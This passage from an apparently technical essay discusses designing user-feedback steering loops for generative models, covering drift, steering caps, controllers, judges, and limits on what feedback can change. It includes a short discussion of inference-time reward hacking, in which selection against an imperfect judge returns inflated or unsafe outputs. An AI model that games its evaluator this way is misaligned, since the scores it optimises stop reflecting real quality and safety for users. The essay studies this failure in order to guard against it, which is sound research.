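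More specific reminders seem to work better. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Compared with no intervention, repeating the full character description reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a general reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27%. Drift fell by 87% when a separate model compared recent behaviour with the intended behaviour and wrote a short correction for the next reply. That model used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so part of its advantage may come from tailoring corrections to those ratings. Intervening only when drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

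These results support restating the request every round and naming anything that has gone missing, but none of the interventions eliminated drift. Dongre and colleagues found that drift sometimes resumed after a reminder. In their rewriting task, the estimated steady level of drift for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was slightly higher with reminders than without.

The more weight the system gives the stored request, the more it hinders a user whose aim has changed, so the interface needs a control for marking a new aim. When the user does this, the system replaces the stored request, measures later outputs against the new one, and reduces the weight of earlier feedback. The session-search model that moved its anchor to each new query is a precedent, and language models in simulated conversations recovered well when users replaced an old constraint. We don't know whether people would remember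 to use such a control, so the system should also ask whether the aim has changed when recent feedback contradicts the request.

### Capping how far feedback can move the output

Restating the request doesn't limit how strong the steering is. Developers still set that strength by ad hoc tuning, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, so the session needs a cap in case they set it too high.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested such a limit on language models. Their method, DIRECTER, makes the model pay more attention to the instruction in the prompt, but checks the effect before choosing each word:

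1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word without steering.
2. It repeats the calculation with steering.
3. The system accepts the steered result if its most likely word had at least half the probability of the unsteered favourite in the first calculation.
4. Otherwise it steers only half as many layers and tries again, until a result passes or no steering is left.

Under DIRECTER's check, if the unsteered favourite had a probability of 40%, for example, the steered favourite must have had at least 20% before steering. On maths problems with strict formatting rules, an earlier steering method reduced correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%. DIRECTER got 86.9% right and followed the format just as well. Adding its check to other steering methods also improved them. The check made generation about 16% slower.

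DIRECTER steers toward a written instruction rather than accumulated feedback, and it checks one word at a time. Many small changes, each acceptable, can still add up to a very different answer. Changes can also add up across rounds of feedback. If the system lets each output move 0.1 from the previous one, ten rounds can move it by 1.0. The loop should therefore measure the total distance from what the model would produce for the same request without feedback.

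A cap can also depend on the material. In Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a small classifier estimates how far each part of a text or image needs steering, and the system mixes the two activations accordingly:

new activation = (1 − h) × unsteered activation + h × steered activation

Here h is close to 0 where the content is already acceptable and close to 1 where it is not. The method reduced toxic text with less loss of general ability than uniform steering, and it worked on an image model too. But the classifier learns from prepared sets of unwanted and neutral examples, which a user who has marked five pictures has not supplied. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) is closer to this situation. Its method weakens steering when an activation already matches the target or when the examples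 provide little evidence about the current prompt.

Control engineers have a related remedy for overshoot. A simple controller makes each correction proportional to the remaining error, and it tends to stop short of the target, much as the anchored system in the brightness example did. Adding up past errors closes the gap but can carry the system past the target. A third term reduces the correction when the error is shrinking quickly:

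correction = P × current error + I × sum of past errors + D × latest change in the error

Suppose the user wants a brightness of 0.6 and the last step moved the picture from 0.2 to 0.5. The error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.3. With P = 0.5, D = 0.2 and no sum of past errors, the next correction is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the system pauses before the target. If the picture then barely changes, the D term nearly vanishes and the picture moves toward the target again.

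*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that common steering methods are proportional controllers, meaning that they correct in proportion to the current error. In its experiments, adding a term for accumulated past errors caused a large overshoot, and adding another for the error's rate of change greatly reduced it. However, the corrections accumulated across the model's layers, not across rounds of feedback. A live session is also harder to control, because the target is unknown and the system has to estimate the error from what the user likes.

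### Exploration, expiry and undo

A cap does not help a user whose ideal picture has not appeared yet. The loop therefore generates some candidates, perhaps two of every eight, without using the feedback. Repeating the original prompt for these may not be enough. If a style appears in 5% of pictures, two pictures per round have only a 34% chance of including it over four rounds. Varying the wording, as APPO does, should raise the odds. In HRFD, Wang and colleagues instead sample evenly across a feature such as brightness while the user's preference is unclear.

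Exploration with pictures takes little effort from the user, who can dismiss a bad one at a glance. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so an exploratory answer may waste a whole turn. Offering an alternative in one line ("I could also set this out as a table") would take less of the user's time.

Old feedback should lose influence unless the user renews it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two schedules for weakening steering within a single output, and both could also be used across rounds of feedback. With linear decay over four rounds, a like would count for 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then nothing. With exponential decay, it might count for 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and would never reach zero. Linear decay is better at removing mistakes, but it also removes corrections that worked. Letting users lock the feedback they want to keep would help. Students used such a lock in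 the search tool with a feedback timeline.

How well a user can undo feedback depends on how the system stores it. If the system keeps a list of marks and rebuilds the prompt or steering vector from scratch each round, deleting a mark removes its direct effect. If it only adds messages to a conversation, the mistake stays in the context. Even with a list, deleting a mark can't remove its indirect effects, because the mark has already influenced which pictures the user saw and judged afterwards.

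### A judge that does not see the feedback

After each round, a separate model scores the new outputs against the stored request, without seeing the likes, the complaints or the conversation. These are withheld because, in the essay-writing experiments, a judge that shared the author's history gave inflated scores. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) also found that models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when a user put it forward in a follow-up message than when they evaluated both answers side by side. The judge should therefore see steered and unsteered outputs together, in random order and without labels.

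ReformIR, the search system by V and colleagues, has a similar arrangement, because its reranker always uses the original query. Nobody has tested the full arrangement in a generator with live feedback.

The judge will make mistakes, and a system that searches for its highest score will find them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that generate many answers and return the one that an imperfect model scores highest. As the number of answers grew, true quality often rose at first and then fell, because the winner was increasingly an answer whose score was too high. In one simulation, the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, yet a less greedy method did about 10% better than picking the top-scoring answer once there were around 50 candidates.

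That method, soft best-of-n, chooses an answer at random but favours high scores, with each answer's chance proportional to e raised to the power λ × score. If two answers score 1 and 0.5 and λ is 2, the higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time. A larger λ makes the choice greedier. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as the selection gets greedier, and they give a way to find the best setting. But finding it requires a sample of true scores, so a developer would have to collect reliable ratings before any session begins.

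In a feedback session, using the judge to flag problems is safer than letting it choose the best output. Even then, filtering outputs and ranking those that pass can still return an unsafe one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses systems that discard outputs a safety model rejects and return the remaining output with the highest quality score. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter by mistake, and outscore every safe one. The system then returns an unsafe output about 8% of the time with 8 candidates, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500.

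A session can limit this amplification by keeping its choice close to a random draw from the outputs that passed the filter, but this can't remove the unsafe outputs among them. The danger also depends on which model scores quality. When Wachi and colleagues used a different one, unsafe choices became rarer as the number of candidates grew. They studied only independent candidates, and suggest that loops which repeatedly steer toward high scores might amplify the filter's errors more strongly.

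### What feedback may not change

A user can approve of an answer because it is flattering, overconfident or unsafe. Wang and colleagues, who developed UPSHIFT, warn against optimising such preferences unconditionally, even when doing so wins more comparisons. An averaged steering vector has no separate settings for "shorter" and "more certain", so a system that learns one may also learn the other.

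AI companies already distinguish between what users may adjust and what they may not. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. In the 2025 versions, neither developers nor users can override the rules at the top, but context or a user's history can change the defaults at the bottom, even without an explicit request. Likes and dislikes fit naturally at that bottom level. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users ask for harsh criticism or crude language, for example, but has hard constraints that no instruction can lift.

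Both documents describe how a model should respond to instructions, but a steering vector isn't an instruction, and it may weaken the behaviour that training was meant to secure. The loop therefore needs safety and factual checks that run on the finished output, use fixed criteria and are not steered. Feedback can still change the tone, length and order of an answer. If a user keeps disliking a correct figure, the system can explain it differently or show its source, but it should not replace the figure.

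These checks will sometimes be wrong, and a fixed check repeats its mistakes however often the user objects. Users therefore need a way to challenge a factual judgement with evidence rather than repeated dislikes.

### Asking before saving

When the session ends, the system discards the feedback unless the user agrees to keep it. It might propose a note such as "prefers warm light in posters" and let the user edit it, limit it to one project or set an expiry date. Even an accurate note can have side effects, such as the increase in sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles.

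By contrast, ChatGPT's background memory currently learns from past chats unless the user chooses a temporary chat. This is more convenient for people who want personalisation, and asking for permission every time would annoy many of them. Some would also agree out of habit. But asking at the end of a session lets them catch an error before it affects later chats, whereas deleting a memory requires them to notice a bad answer and trace its cause.

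Asking users about a steering vector is harder because nobody can read it. The system could show them two answers to the same sample question, one generated with the vector and one without, and ask which they would prefer in future. No one has tested whether people can make that choice reliably.

### A five-round session with invented numbers

Four measures let the system follow a session as it happens. For a set of pictures, it could calculate them like this:

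- **Similarity to the request:** the judge's average score for how well the steered pictures fit the stored request, from 0 to 1.
- **Variety:** 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of steered pictures, as in the FABRIC experiments.
- **Distance from the unsteered output:** the system generates each picture again from the same starting noise but without feedback, and takes 1 minus the similarity of the two versions.
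- **Approval:** the share of steered pictures that the user likes.

Generating the unsteered versions roughly doubles the computation, but the judge can also use them as a baseline for similarity. For text, the system could compare the steered model's next-word probabilities with the unsteered model's. Dongre and colleagues made a similar comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the reference. Their measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. If the unsteered model gives two words 50% each and the steered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

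Suppose a user asks for a poster of a harbour with three fishing boats. The first batch has eight unsteered pictures. Each later batch has six steered pictures and two exploratory ones, which the table leaves out. The loop caps distance at 0.30. It also stops to ask the user a question if similarity falls more than 0.10 below that of the unsteered versions, or if variety drops below half its starting value. All the numbers are invented.

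| Round | Similarity to request | Variety | Distance from unsteered | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 83% |

In round 1, the user likes two pictures, both with warm evening light. Round 2 has more of that light, and the user likes three of the six steered pictures, all of which have a large orange sky. In round 3, the steering first produces pictures at a distance of 0.38, which is above the cap, so the loop weakens the steering and generates the pictures again, bringing the distance down to the cap.

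In round 3, the sky now fills most of each picture, and four of the six have no boats. Similarity has fallen to 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the unsteered versions, and variety is less than half of what it was. The cap did not prevent these changes because it limits how far the pictures move but not in which direction. The user likes five of the six pictures, so a system that tracked only approval would treat this as the best round so far.

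The system temporarily sets aside the five new likes. It tells the user that most of the pictures have lost their boats and asks whether the aim has changed. The user replies that the boats matter but the light is right. The system then goes back to the preferences it had after round 2, adds the warm light, and explicitly asks for the three boats in the next prompt. In round 4 the boats return, but approval drops because the pictures are less dramatic. By round 5, approval is back at 83% and the pictures still fit the request.

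If the user had wanted an empty harbour at sunset instead, the system would have stored that as the new request. The judge would then have scored the round 3 pictures again, perhaps at 0.85, and they would no longer have counted as drift.

The four measures would not catch every problem. A picture can keep its boats and stay within the cap but have warmer colours than any picture the user approved, so the system also has to compare its warmth with that of the warmest picture the user liked. With only six pictures, a single like changes approval by 17 percentage points. A developer should run the measures on sessions without feedback, see how much they vary by chance, and set the alarms outside that range.

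### Do safeguards override what users want?

In round 3 the user was happy with the outputs, but the loop interrupted because of a request typed several minutes earlier. People often discover what they want by looking, which is the main reason to let them give feedback. On this view, five likes out of six are better evidence of what the user wants than the opening request, and the interruption gives the loop's interpretation of that request more weight than the user's current judgement.

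The objection isn't decisive, because the loop prompts the user to say whether they want the change instead of simply rejecting the new pictures. The answer settles the matter, which the likes can't do because the user may have been judging the light without noticing the missing boats. But a message about missing boats may make some people feel that they ought to want boats, so the interface should make "I prefer it this way" as easy to choose as going back. Frequent false alarms would also lead people to dismiss the question without reading it.

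The cap is harder to defend because it takes effect without the user's agreement. Someone who wants a wildly distorted harbour will hit the cap quickly and may respond by exaggerating their feedback, which makes the feedback less informative. The system should notify users when the cap takes effect and let them raise it. The participants who tried steerable chatbots also wanted to see and change such settings. In an image session, setting the cap too high usually just wastes a few pictures, and the user can decide whether that is worth it.

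Safety limits are different because the output can harm people who never agreed to the setting. Accuracy falls in between. A person who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable wants the correct answer, even if they press "like" on a more comforting one. But a novelist may want a false account of a battle, and a debater may want only one side of a case. The system should accept such requests when users make them openly, and apply the accuracy check to what it presents as true. It can also respond warmly to someone who wants encouragement about a manuscript without falsely assuring them that publishers will accept it.

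Approval during the session can't show whether safeguards help users, since the safeguards lowered approval in round 4 of the example. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to a feedback loop with or without safeguards, then ask them a week later whether they had used the result and whether it was what they needed.
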